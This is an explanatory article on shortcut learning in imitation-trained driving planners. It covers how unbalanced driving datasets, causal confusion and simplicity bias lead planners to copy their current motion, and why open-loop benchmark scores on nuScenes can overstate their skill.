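# Shortcut learning in driving planners trained on unbalanced data

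## What do driving planners learn from, and what is a shortcut?

A driving planner is the part of an automated vehicle's software that outputs the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. Engineers long wrote planners by hand, as rules or optimisation problems. A learned planner is a neural network, or part of one, trained to match recordings of an expert's driving. Most driving is uneventful, so most recordings show a vehicle going straight, holding its speed or standing still. A network can match such recordings closely with a rule that has little to do with the road, such as continuing the current motion, but the rule fails when the road bends, the light turns green or a pedestrian steps out. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut.

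Two faults in the data can produce a shortcut, and the literature often treats them as a single problem. The recordings may contain too few examples of some situation. Or they may contain plenty of examples, but none in which following the misleading cue would lead to the wrong action. In that case, adding more recordings of the same kind does not lower the score of a planner that relies on the shortcut.

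### Inputs, outputs and training

Some planners work from raw sensor data. In *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark paper, the network receives images from eight cameras and a merged scan from five lidars (laser scanners that measure distance), for the present moment and optionally for three earlier ones, half a second apart. Other planners start from a list of objects instead of images. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) gives its network each nearby vehicle, pedestrian, obstacle, stop sign and traffic light as a box with a position, plus a simple overhead drawing of the surrounding 64 metres of road. A simulator supplies those positions without error, so researchers call such a network a privileged planner. Privileged planners suit experiments well because an experimenter can move or delete a box and see how the plan changes, which is much harder to do convincingly in a camera image.

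Planners of both designs often also take in the ego status, meaning the vehicle's speed, acceleration and turning rate. The ego status usually comes with a driving command (turn left, turn right or go straight), which stands in for a navigation system. Most planners tested on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recordings, get a command computed from the point where the human driver ended up. According to *NAVSIM*, this gives the planner part of the answer, and the NAVSIM benchmark takes its commands from the lane map instead.

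A driving planner usually outputs a trajectory, a series of future positions covering three or four seconds. Some networks predict the path and speed separately. One is TransFuser++, which Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) trained on simulated driving for *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*. It outputs ten points along the desired path and a target speed, which a conventional controller then turns into steering, throttle and brake commands.

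The standard way to train a planner is imitation learning. An expert drives while a recorder stores inputs and actions; the expert is a human in real recordings and often a rule-based program in a simulator. Suppose the recording has N moments, with input xᵢ and expert action aᵢ at moment i. Training adjusts the network π to make the average mismatch small:

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(xᵢ) − aᵢ‖

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses only this formula. The formula weights every moment equally, so a situation influences the result in proportion to how often it occurs. It also has no term for the expert's reasons, so a network that produces the right action from the wrong part of the input scores as well as one that uses the right part.

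*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to ALVINN, a small early network by Dean Pomerleau that kept a test vehicle in its lane on public roads. The survey also identifies both of the features above as hazards. Straight driving at a steady speed dominates the datasets, and the inputs have so many dimensions that accidental correlations with the expert's actions are common.

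### Two ways to score a planner

In open-loop evaluation, a tester replays a recording, has the planner output a trajectory at each moment, and compares it with what the human driver did next. The recorded vehicle follows the human's path whatever the planner proposes. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives a simulated or real vehicle, so its actions determine its next inputs.

The usual open-loop measures on nuScenes are L2 error and collision rate. L2 error is the straight-line distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions, typically one, two and three seconds ahead. For the collision rate, the tester checks whether the planned path overlaps the recorded movements of other road users every half second, or six times in a three-second plan. Older implementations divided the number of overlaps by the number of checks, so a plan that struck a car at one check out of six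 counted as a sixth of a collision. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, count any overlap as a full collision. They also list weaknesses that this change does not fix. Other road users keep to their recorded paths and never brake or give way in response to the plan. Existing code also holds the vehicle's heading fixed along the whole plan, which puts its corners in the wrong place during a turn.

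Five datasets and simulators recur in this research:

- nuScenes consists of 1,000 recorded scenes of about 20 seconds each, with six cameras, of which 700 serve for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing, as *CLEAR* (2026) describes it.
- nuPlan is a collection of 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, with a simulator attached, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, built for planning research.
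- NAVSIM takes recordings from nuPlan, has the planner commit to a single four-second plan, and scores a simple overhead simulation of that plan for collisions, staying on the road, progress, safety margins and comfort.
- CARLA is a simulator with computer-generated towns, traffic and sensor data, in which researchers can stage events too dangerous or too rare to record.
- Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in CARLA with 220 routes of about 150 metres, and its training set holds 2 million frames from 10,000 short clips, by the account in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

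Open-loop and closed-loop scores can rank the same planners in opposite order. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested several baselines both ways on nuPlan, with all scores between 0 and 1. In open loop, UrbanDriver, a network trained by imitation, scored 0.90, while a rule-based planner that follows the lane centre and keeps its distance from the car ahead scored 0.30. In closed loop, with the other traffic replayed from the recording, the rule-based planner scored 0.73 and UrbanDriver 0.68. When the simulated traffic could react, the gap widened, with scores of 0.76 and 0.67, though the rule-based planner may have had an unfair advantage here because the simulated cars followed much the same rules. The paper attributes UrbanDriver's drop in closed loop to covariate shift, in which small deviations bring the vehicle into situations that the recordings do not contain.

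### A shortcut at a construction site

At a construction site in the CARLA simulator, a warning sign with a group of traffic cones behind it blocks the lane. The networks learn to drive by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert program, which gets past the site by shifting its planned path into the next lane around the spot where the simulator will place the obstacle. As a result, cones appear together with a swerve in the recordings.

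Gerstenecker and colleagues trained their object-list planner on such data and then edited the scene. When they removed the cones but left the warning sign in the lane, the planner did not react to the obstacle. When they moved the whole site to the opposite lane, the planner planned to swerve as if its own lane were blocked. It also changed its path when the site was beside the road.

The link between cones and swerving is a spurious correlation, a statistical association between an input and the expert's action that does not reflect what caused the action. The shortcut is "swerve when there are cones", which scores well when cones and blocked lanes appear together and fails when they don't. The imitator's underlying error is called causal confusion, which means mistaking an effect of the expert's action, or something that accompanies it, for its cause. The edited example scenes show that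 this planner had the shortcut, but they don't measure how often it matters on the road.

The training data included many construction sites, so rarity does not explain the result. Gerstenecker and colleagues built their data on the dataset of Zimmerlin and colleagues, who had collected 50 routes for each of CARLA's newer scenario types. But the data had no construction sites without cones, and none where the car did not need to swerve. The PlanT 2.0 paper therefore proposes a wider range of obstacles as the remedy.

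The misleading cue can also be the vehicle's own motion. On a straight road, keeping the present speed, heading and turning rate is right most of the time, which is why Li and colleagues describe ego status as a shortcut. Researchers call it copycat behaviour when a planner repeats its recent action or motion instead of responding to the scene. How well a planner can perform using ego status alone depends heavily on what the recordings contain.

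### How uneven the recordings are

People who call a driving dataset unbalanced may mean that it has an uneven mix of steering angles or driving commands, of scenario types, or of easy and hard scenes. They may also mean that the right action seldom changes from one moment to the next.

In the most familiar count for steering, Li and colleagues find that 73.9% of the nuScenes data shows straight driving. In the part used for evaluation, 87% of samples have a command to go straight and 13% a command to turn. These figures should not be expected to agree with the first, which describes the shape of the driven path rather than the command. Of the 6,019 samples in the validation set, 5,119 have the full three seconds of recorded future needed to compute the evaluation measures. If the 13% refers to those, published results on turning are based on roughly 670 samples. The number of separate turns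 is smaller, because the dataset has a sample every half second and one turn yields several.

With such a mixture, the average error mostly reflects driving straight. Li and colleagues built a camera-based planner without ego status whose L2 error at three seconds was 0.78 metres under a command to go straight and 1.23 metres under a command to turn. Its overall error was 0.83 metres. Doubling the error on turns would add only about 0.16 metres to the overall error, less than many of the differences between planners in the same comparison.

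*Driving into the Future* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the video-generating network Drive-WM, gives a finer count of nuScenes. It reports that a large proportion of frames combine a steering angle under 30 degrees with a speed of 10 to 20 metres per second. (That is 36 to 72 km/h, which seems fast for city recordings, so the unit may be a mistake.) The researchers cut the recordings into 1,048 clips of a single manoeuvre each and sorted them into a grid of 32 steering bins by 11 speed bins. They then drew 36 clips from every occupied bin, repeating clips where necessary, for a total of 7,272. Dividing 7,272 by 36 gives 202 occupied bins out of 352. Some of the 150 empty bins are for combinations that sensible drivers avoid, such as a hard turn at motorway speed. Repeating clips can make up the numbers in a bin that has only a few, but it can't fill an empty one.

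City driving elsewhere looks similar. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) tagged 182,032 eleven-second scenarios from the Las Vegas part of nuPlan: 89.6% as straight, 29.4% as stopped and 15.5% as taking place at an intersection. A scenario can carry several tags, so at least 19% are both straight and stopped. The share of straight driving is somewhat inflated because the researchers had already removed all lane changes, as they wanted a planner that keeps its distance in traffic.

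Counting by scenario type gives far more extreme ratios. nuPlan has 73 types, including merging, turning and stopping at a traffic light. Wang, Taş and colleagues (2025) write in *FlowDrive*, a paper on a planner trained with rebalanced data, that a million sampled training scenarios might include about 350,000 simple stationary ones and a single lane change behind a lead vehicle. Their "might" suggests an order of magnitude rather than an exact count. Some of these lane changes have probably gone unlabelled, because nuPlan's makers found scenarios with automated database queries tuned more for correct hits than for catching every instance. Even if the queries missed 99 in 100, the ratio would still be 3,500 to one.

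nuPlan's test data has much the same skew as its training data, and by design: Karnchanachari and colleagues divided the recordings so that each portion has a similar mix of days, cities and scenarios. That is good statistical practice. It also means that a rule which fits the common scenarios in training will meet the same common scenarios in any test that samples the held-out data as it comes.

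The simplest way to measure the difficulty of driving data is to test a very basic planner on it. *NAVSIM* uses one that holds its current speed and heading. On OpenScene, a 120-hour version of nuPlan, this baseline earns 79% on the benchmark's score, while the human drivers earn 91%. *NAVSIM* then dropped every scene in which the baseline scored above 0.8, along with scenes in which the recorded human scored below 0.8, since those tend to have faulty labels or no acceptable solution. On the remaining scenes, the baseline fell to 22% and the humans rose to 95%. Both changes are partly due to the filter, which removes the baseline's high scores and the humans' low ones. But the filter only guarantees a baseline score of 80% or less, so a score of 22% means that holding speed and heading works poorly in most of the remaining scenes.

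Difficulty also depends on the test. A very similar straight-line planner scored 0.32 in nuPlan's own closed-loop evaluation, which uses data from the same source but different measures and a different selection of scenarios.

The last kind of unevenness is over time. Zimmerlin and colleagues compared each frame of their simulated driving with the previous one to see whether the right answer had changed. They counted a change when the target speed differed by more than 0.1 metres per second, or when the direction to any point on the desired path differed by more than half a degree. About 40% of frames changed by this measure. In the other 60%, a network that repeated the previous answer would be right to within those margins. The 40% figure depends on the margins and the frame rate, and it comes from routes chosen because something happens on them, so it would probably be lower for ordinary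 commuting.

### Balanced in one count, skewed in another

These counts classify the same recordings in different ways. A scenario type describes the situation around the vehicle, while a steering angle describes what the vehicle does in it. A scenario labelled as a left turn at a traffic light may consist mostly of waiting for the light. Bench2Drive has five test routes for each of its 44 scenario types, but the event that defines the type may occupy only a few seconds of a route.

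Zimmerlin and colleagues had this problem in their own data. They had drawn equal numbers of routes for each of the new scenario types, then added driving from CARLA's older towns, and braking was still the most common of their eight target-speed classes. Standard TransFuser++ training weights each class in inverse proportion to its frequency, and their paper lists weights of 0.29 for braking and 4.76 for the rarest class. The full list of weights implies that braking makes up about 43% of the frames and the rarest class under 3%.

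The braking class includes both long waits at red lights, where the frames are interchangeable, and the brief stops for a pedestrian or a stop sign on which safety depends. Correcting the imbalance by speed class gives both the same weight of 0.29, so it reduces the influence of the brief stops as much as that of the long waits. The planner drove slightly better once the researchers removed the weights.

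The FlowDrive paper separates two of the counts. In one scheme, Wang and colleagues sample rare scenario types more often. In the other, they ignore the labels, sort the expert's future paths into 20 clusters by shape, and sample rare shapes more often. Neither grouping determines the other. Two scenarios with the same label can call for quite different paths. Vehicles standing still for a red light, a queue or a pedestrian all have the same stationary path, so clustering by shape cannot tell them apart.

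Correcting one imbalance in the data sometimes reduces another. NAVSIM's difficulty filter removed mainly stationary scenes and fast straight driving, which left the recorded paths more evenly spread from left to right. But the filter also discards scenes in which holding course works well, so a planner trained only on the remaining scenes would have few examples of when it is right to carry on or stay put.

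A dataset could also be even in all four counts while every example of a manoeuvre looked the same. The expert PDM-Lite, for instance, changes lanes along nearly identical paths. When Gerstenecker and colleagues placed their planner's vehicle closer to an obstacle than the expert had ever been, the planner did not steepen the lane change to fit the shorter distance, and its planned path ran into the obstacle.

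## Why does a majority of routine driving teach a planner the wrong rule?

Behaviour cloning weights every recorded moment equally, so a rule that fails only at rare moments can have a lower training loss than one that handles those moments correctly. The small recording below is an invented example.

### Six changes in 600 frames

Suppose a recording has 600 frames, and the expert is either driving or standing still in each one, switching between the two six times. A network could learn to repeat the expert's last action, which is wrong only on the 6 frames where the expert switches. It could also learn a rule based on the traffic light and the car ahead. If that rule is 97% accurate, it is wrong on 18 frames. Training favours copying because it makes a third as many errors, even though it is wrong at every start and every stop.

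Combining the two signals doesn't help in this example. If visual misreadings are equally common in all frames, the visual signal contradicts the last action on about 24 frames, of which 6 are real switches and 18 are misreadings, so it is right about one time in four when the two disagree. A network with only these two yes-or-no signals therefore makes the fewest errors by never acting on the visual one, unless vision is more than 99% accurate. A real network has more information, since a light that has turned green stays green for many frames and a misreading may not last. Still, copying the last action doesn't necessarily mean that training went wrong, because it is the best rule available with these signals and this way of scoring.

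Recording more driving of the same kind does not change which rule makes fewer errors, because ten times the frames would give 60 errors against the visual rule's 180. Tampuu and colleagues cite a case in which more training data made a planner generalise worse. They suggest that a network trained for average accuracy may lose some accuracy in rare, hard situations to fit common ones more precisely. A large enough share of switching frames would reverse the ranking. If each counted a little over three times, the visual rule would have the lower total, which is the idea behind rebalancing.

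Copying the last action also works far better on a recording than on the road. On the recording, the rule is wrong for one frame at each switch. Once the expert has moved off, the last action is "drive" and the rule is right again. When the planner itself drives, the last action is its own, so a moving vehicle never stops and a stopped vehicle never starts, whatever the light does. Researchers call the second failure the inertia problem. The visual rule makes three times as many errors on the recording, but each error lasts only until the next correct reading.

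### Weighing the vehicle's motion against the camera

Most networks don't choose between cues so starkly. Suppose instead that a planner has two estimates of the right trajectory, one extrapolated from the ego status and one from the camera images. Each equals the right answer plus a random error that averages zero, and the two errors are independent. The planner gives the ego status a weight w and vision the remaining 1 − w. If E and V are the error variances of the two estimates, the variance of the combined error is

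w²E + (1 − w)²V

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2wE = 2(1 − w)V, so the best weight is w = V / (E + V).

Extrapolating the current motion is nearly always right on straight roads, so let its mean squared error, E, be 0.04 there. It is badly wrong in turns, so let E be 4 there. Vision has a variance of 1 in both. If a planner must use one weight everywhere, the best weight on extrapolation depends on the average of E over its training data. With 90% straight driving, that average is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.436, and the best weight is 1/(1 + 0.436), or 0.70. With 50% straight driving, the average is 2.02 and the best weight is 0.33.

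| How the planner sets w | w | Error variance on straights | Error variance in turns | Average when 90% is straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight, trained on 90% straight driving | 0.70 | 0.11 | 2.03 | 0.30 |
| One weight, trained on 50% straight driving | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| A separate weight for each kind of scene | 0.96 and 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

The planner trained on mostly straight driving has about twice the error variance in turns that it would have using the camera alone, which has a variance of 1. Balancing the data more than halves the planner's error variance in turns but quadruples it on straights. Anyone who tested both planners on ordinary recordings, which are 90% straight driving, would conclude that balancing had made the planner worse.

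A planner that can set a different weight for each type of scene avoids most of this problem. It uses 1/1.04, or 0.96, on straights and 1/5, or 0.20, in turns, where its variance is 0.80. None of these values depends on the mix of scenes. So in this model, the imbalance causes harm only because the planner must use one weight for every scene. A neural network doesn't have this restriction. It can detect a bend and rely less on the current motion there, which would cut its average error considerably. Why large networks may still fail to do this needs a separate explanation.

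### Why a flexible network can keep the shortcut

The available explanations concern the order in which networks learn things. In the experiments below, researchers tested these explanations on artificial data and ordinary photographs, not on driving data.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several cues each give the right answer but differ in complexity, measured by how many straight pieces the boundary between the two classes needs. One dataset had 50 inputs, each of which could separate the classes perfectly on its own. One input needed only a single threshold to do this, while each of the other 49 needed several. After training, the researchers shuffled inputs across examples so that they no longer carried any information. Shuffling the simple input reduced the networks to guessing, but their predictions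 stayed the same when all 49 others were shuffled.

The networks could use the complicated inputs, since networks of the same design reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one before training. The same kind of shortcut appeared with images that each showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks learned only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

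In those datasets the cues always give the same answer, so a network loses no accuracy by using the simple one. In another test, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time, while the complicated ones were always right. Small networks still relied on the simple cue alone and scored about 95% on new examples, even after the researchers searched over learning rates and other training settings. They scored between 98% and nearly 100% on the training examples, so they had probably memorised most of the exceptions without learning the rule that explains them.

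Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because nobody had a rigorous general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the preference for simple features, though only for networks with a single hidden layer. For driving, the argument would be that extending the current speed and heading takes a nearly linear calculation on a few numbers, while finding a red light in a camera image takes a highly nonlinear one on many pixels. That comparison seems plausible to me, but the experiments with digits and thresholds don't measure it.

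A related explanation concerns how strongly each example affects the network during training. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, an example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to wrong answers. In the 600-frame recording, every frame pulls with a strength of 0.5 while the network is undecided. Once the network has learned to copy the last action with 99% confidence, each of the 594 steady frames pulls with a strength of 0.01 and each of the six switching frames with 0.99. The total pull towards using the traffic light has then fallen to about a twenty-fifth of its initial strength. Half of it comes from the six frames on which copying fails, and without them it would approach zero as the network's confidence grew.

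*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described it in terms of frequency, with common features slowing the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, define it by strength. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens with two coupled features of unequal strength in a simplified, linearised network that sorts examples into two classes. They illustrate it with a book of chess games in which a red arrow marks the best move. A network can fit the whole book by following the arrows, after which training no longer pushes it to learn chess, even though the book contains everything needed to learn it.

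Their experiment, in which a network had to tell low digits from high ones, resembles the choice between copying and looking. The digits were coloured, and the colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images. The shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. A network trained in the standard way scored 91.1% on the training images. On test images where the colour usually indicated the wrong label, it scored 23.7%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained only on grey digits.

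The proof assumes a cross-entropy loss, so it doesn't apply directly to the many planners trained on the distance between planned and recorded positions. With plain distance, the gradient from an example doesn't shrink as the planned position approaches the recorded one, and it disappears only when they match exactly. A planner that picks its target speed from a set of classes, as TransFuser++ does, is closer to the case in the proof.

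In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked whether networks use a misleading cue even when the reliable cue is always right and just as simple. Their running example is telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. They found two mechanisms that lead networks to use the misleading cue.

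The geometric one concerns the size of the weights. A classifier needs larger weights to separate many animals by shape than to separate a few, probably because a larger collection contains more hard cases. Training of this kind tends towards the smallest weights that still separate everything by a fixed margin. The weights can be smaller if the classifier uses the background for the majority and relies on shape only as much as the few cows on sand and camels on grass require.

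The statistical reason is that training takes a very long time to remove an early error. If the background agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, the first training steps push the weight on the background in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p is 0.9 and zero when the data are balanced. In later steps, the influence of the background relative to shape falls as one over the logarithm of training time. Halving it therefore takes roughly the square of the number of steps, for example a million instead of a thousand.

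To isolate this second mechanism in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image in a set, one with an added cue that agreed with the label and one with the cue reversed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the reversed ones ten to one. Although the duplicates added no new information, networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced one, both with digits and with small photographs.

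Balancing the data may not be enough to prevent this. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a network's preference for simplicity can do harm even without an obvious shortcut, when one group of examples is more complex for it than another. So a planner could still handle turns worse than straight roads, however many turns the dataset contains.

### The brake light on the dashboard

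So far the misleading cue has been one that is often right. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe one that is right almost by definition. Two networks of the same design learn to drive from the same recordings. The images for one show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The images for the other have the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the brake light is on. On the road the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the light comes on. (This is a thought experiment; the measurements come later in their paper.)

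*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) describes the error in terms of probabilities. In the recordings, the probability of braking is close to 1 when the light is on and close to 0 when it is off. Behaviour cloning learns these conditional probabilities. But if somebody switched the light on by hand, the driver would brake no more often than before. If the driver brakes in 10% of all frames, the probability of braking after such an intervention is 10%, whether the light is switched on or off.

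De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five standard control problems: driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a simulated one-legged robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One group of networks received the expert's previous action, either as an extra input or as a small symbol on the game screen. The other group received random noise in place of the extra input, or the unaltered screen. Both groups used the same network designs and training demonstrations, and all the networks matched held-out demonstrations almost perfectly.

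In use, the networks without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Those with it needed many more demonstrations to score as well, or never did. In Pong, the networks with the previous action fitted the held-out demonstrations better but played worse.

The statistics of the recordings did little to identify the misleading input. In the hill-climbing task, the previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the two inputs that the expert used carried 0.38 and 0.71. De Haan and colleagues therefore propose a method that tests different sets of inputs in the environment or collects more answers from the expert.

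Their evidence on driving comes from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained planners in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the vehicle's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

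The planner with the history predicted the recordings better but drove worse on every measure, though the spread in collisions is wide. Unlike a brake light, a history of positions contains useful information as well as a record of past actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this as the common form of the problem. A planner can infer its last action from a few consecutive observations, even when that action isn't an input.

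### Is the problem one of causes or of feedback?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that the problem occurs but dispute de Haan and colleagues' explanation of it. De Haan and colleagues describe the previous state and action as a confounder, a common cause that links the brake light to the next action. Confounders do the most harm when they are hidden. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a program without a calendar could conclude that higher prices sell more tickets. Spencer and colleagues object that there is no confounding in the strict sense in the control experiments, because the network's inputs include all the relevant variables.

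*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the brake light as a case of hidden confounding, where the hazard on the road is the hidden variable that causes both the braking and the light. This explanation fits a planner whose camera misses the hazard, but it fits less well when the hazard, such as a pedestrian, is plainly visible in the image.

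Spencer and colleagues attribute the failure to covariate shift driven by feedback, in which the planner's actions become part of its later inputs, so one mistaken "brake" makes the next one more likely. They also give bounds on the errors. Let ε be the share of recorded frames on which the planner disagrees with the expert, and T the number of frames in a drive. Ideally, the planner would disagree with the expert on about Tε frames when it drives itself, but in the worst case, behaviour cloning can produce errors that grow with T²ε. For the copying rule, ε is 0.01 and T is 600, so the ideal figure is 6 and the worst-case figure is 3,600. The worst-case figure exceeds the number of frames, so the bound doesn't rule out complete failure. A copier that starts from a standstill, in a drive where the expert would be moving half the time, is wrong on about 300 frames.

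How bad things get depends on which situations the expert's recordings cover, and here Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- In the easy regime, the network is able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and with enough data ε goes to zero.
- In the intermediate regime, some error is unavoidable, but the expert visits every situation now and then, so the planner meets none of them more than C times as often as the expert did. Errors then grow with TCε at most.
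- In the hard regime, some error is unavoidable and the planner reaches situations that the expert never visited. Without further help from the expert, nothing in the data shows how to recover.

The constant C can be large. In the 600-frame recording, the expert is at a green light after standing still in the previous frame only 3 times, once for each restart. A copier stuck at the light is in that situation for about half its drive, or 300 frames, so C is about 100. TCε is then 600, which is again every frame in the drive.

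Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments in which earlier papers, including that of de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor results for behaviour cloning. With stronger optimisation and different networks, they got reasonable results. On seven common control tasks with 25 demonstrations each, plain behaviour cloning mostly came within the expert's margin of error. They conclude that these tasks are too easy to show the problems engineers have with real vehicles. This weakens the control experiments as evidence that extra inputs must do harm, but it doesn't affect the driving results from the video game.

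The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Spencer and colleagues hold that behaviour cloning finds the right policy if the network has all relevant variables, unlimited data and full support, meaning that every relevant combination of inputs occurs in the recordings. A brake light that always comes on with the brake violates full support, because even unlimited recordings would contain no frame with the light on and the driver's foot off the pedal.

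### Too few counterexamples, or none

A counterexample here is a frame in which following the misleading cue gives the wrong action. The experiments above come close to testing separately what happens when counterexamples are scarce and when there are none.

The ten-to-one experiment of Nagarajan and colleagues is the cleanest test of imbalance because it kept every image with a misleading cue and changed only the proportions. The networks still relied more on the cue. Pezeshki and colleagues found something similar when they trained a network to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of faces. Only 1,387 of about 162,000 training pictures showed blond men. The network was right 94.6% of the time overall but 40.4% of the time on blond men, the group it handled worst, so those counterexamples were not enough to prevent a shortcut. Imbalance alone can therefore produce a shortcut, at least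 in networks with ordinary training. In theory, its effect shrinks with longer training and a more flexible network, as the planner with a separate weight for each kind of scene illustrates.

The best evidence that a lack of counterexamples can cause shortcut learning comes from a dataset by Shah and colleagues in which 50 inputs always agree. Neither class was rare, yet the networks used one input and ignored the other 49. The planner that swerved for cones is a similar case in driving, since its training data had plenty of construction sites but none without cones.

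A lack of counterexamples allows a shortcut but doesn't favor it. If the cue always matches the right action in training, both rules have the same training error, and something else, such as the preference for simple features, must favor the wrong one. If the misleading input had been the complicated one, the same networks would presumably have learned the right rule by luck. Imbalance can also give the wrong rule a lower error than an imperfect version of the right one, as with 6 errors against 18.

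Giving rare frames more weight can help only if the recordings contain some. When a planner learns to copy its current motion, some of the examples it needs are rare and others are almost entirely missing. Every recording with a turn or a restart contains counterexamples to the rule, but the planner's own mistakes can lead it into situations that the recordings barely cover. Attentive drivers move off soon after the light changes, so the recordings contain a few frames of a vehicle at rest in front of a light that has just turned green, but hardly any of a vehicle that has been at rest for ten seconds in front of a green light and an empty road. A planner that sees a long enough history can tell these situations apart, so if it fails to move off during the first few frames, it ends up in a situation for which it has almost no examples.

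## How can a planner score well without looking at the road?

If copying the current motion is right most of the time, a planner should be able to match ordinary recordings closely without seeing the road. In May 2023, researchers at Baidu built such a planner and tested it on nuScenes, a dataset originally designed for object detection that *TAD E2E* (2025) describes as the most widely used for open-loop tests. The planner used no camera or lidar data, yet its average L2 error was lower than that of every camera-based planner in the comparison.

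### Driving from 21 numbers

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents AD-MLP, a planner named after the multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Its input is 21 numbers: twelve for the vehicle's position and heading at four recent moments, three for its velocity and turning rate, three for its acceleration, and three for the driving command. Two layers of 512 units turn these into six future positions and headings, half a second apart. The network has about 283,000 adjustable weights, and training took six passes through the data on a single graphics card.

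The main comparisons were with UniAD and VAD, two planners that find road users and lane markings in camera images, predict how the traffic will move, and then plan a path. AD-MLP had an average L2 error of 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD. Its collision rate was 0.19%, compared with 0.14% for VAD and 0.31% for UniAD.

Zhai and colleagues also added the inputs one at a time. With past positions alone, the error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration cut it to 0.49, then velocity to 0.35 and the driving command to 0.29. Part of the command's benefit comes from the recorded future, because the command is labelled a turn if the car shifts sideways by more than two metres within the next three seconds.

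Zhai and colleagues called AD-MLP an "impractical toy" that could not drive a real vehicle, and drew their conclusion about the test rather than the planner. Their first results gave it an L2 error of 0.23 metres and a collision rate of 0.12%. In October 2023, after a reader found a mistake in the training data, the team raised both figures to the current ones. AD-MLP still had a lower L2 error than VAD after the correction, but no longer had a lower collision rate.

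That difference in collision rate is too small to mean much, since Zhai and colleagues count it as two or three samples out of 4,819. The collision check was also crude. It divided the ground into squares half a metre wide and counted a collision when the planned vehicle and an obstacle shared a square. It flagged about 2% of the human drivers' paths as collisions, although none took place during the recordings. With squares of 0.6 metres, it flagged 3%. The standard code discards samples in which the human driver's path is flagged, but it still applies the same coarse check to the planners' paths.

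### The same plans, two different errors

The comparison with UniAD has a larger problem. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) points out that VAD and an older planner, ST-P3, compute both L2 error and collision rate differently from UniAD. Zhai and colleagues used ST-P3's code to score their own planner but copied the other planners' scores from the VAD paper.

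UniAD's figure for three seconds is the error at the three-second point. VAD's is the average error over all six points up to three seconds. *CodeWAM* (2026), a more recent planner paper, writes the second convention out as

L2(h) = (1/K) Σₖ eₖ

where eₖ is the mean error at the k-th half-second point and K is the number of points up to the horizon h: two, four or six. The published score is the mean of L2(1 s), L2(2 s) and L2(3 s).

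Averaging makes the error smaller because plans start close to the recorded path and drift away from it. UniAD's published errors at one, two and three seconds are 0.48, 0.96 and 1.65 metres. Interpolating the half-second points and applying VAD's convention gives an average of about 0.62 metres instead of 1.03. So AD-MLP's lead over UniAD is real but much smaller than it looked. The discrepancy persists in recent work. *MOVER* (2026) reports an average L2 error of 0.28 metres for its planner by one convention and 0.55 by the other.

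VAD's convention also favours extrapolation. The points at 0.5 and 1 second count toward all three averages, while those at 2.5 and 3 seconds count only toward the last, so the first second accounts for 61% of the final score's weight and the third second for 11%. A vehicle's position half a second from now depends almost entirely on its current speed, whatever is on the road ahead.

### Removing the recorded path

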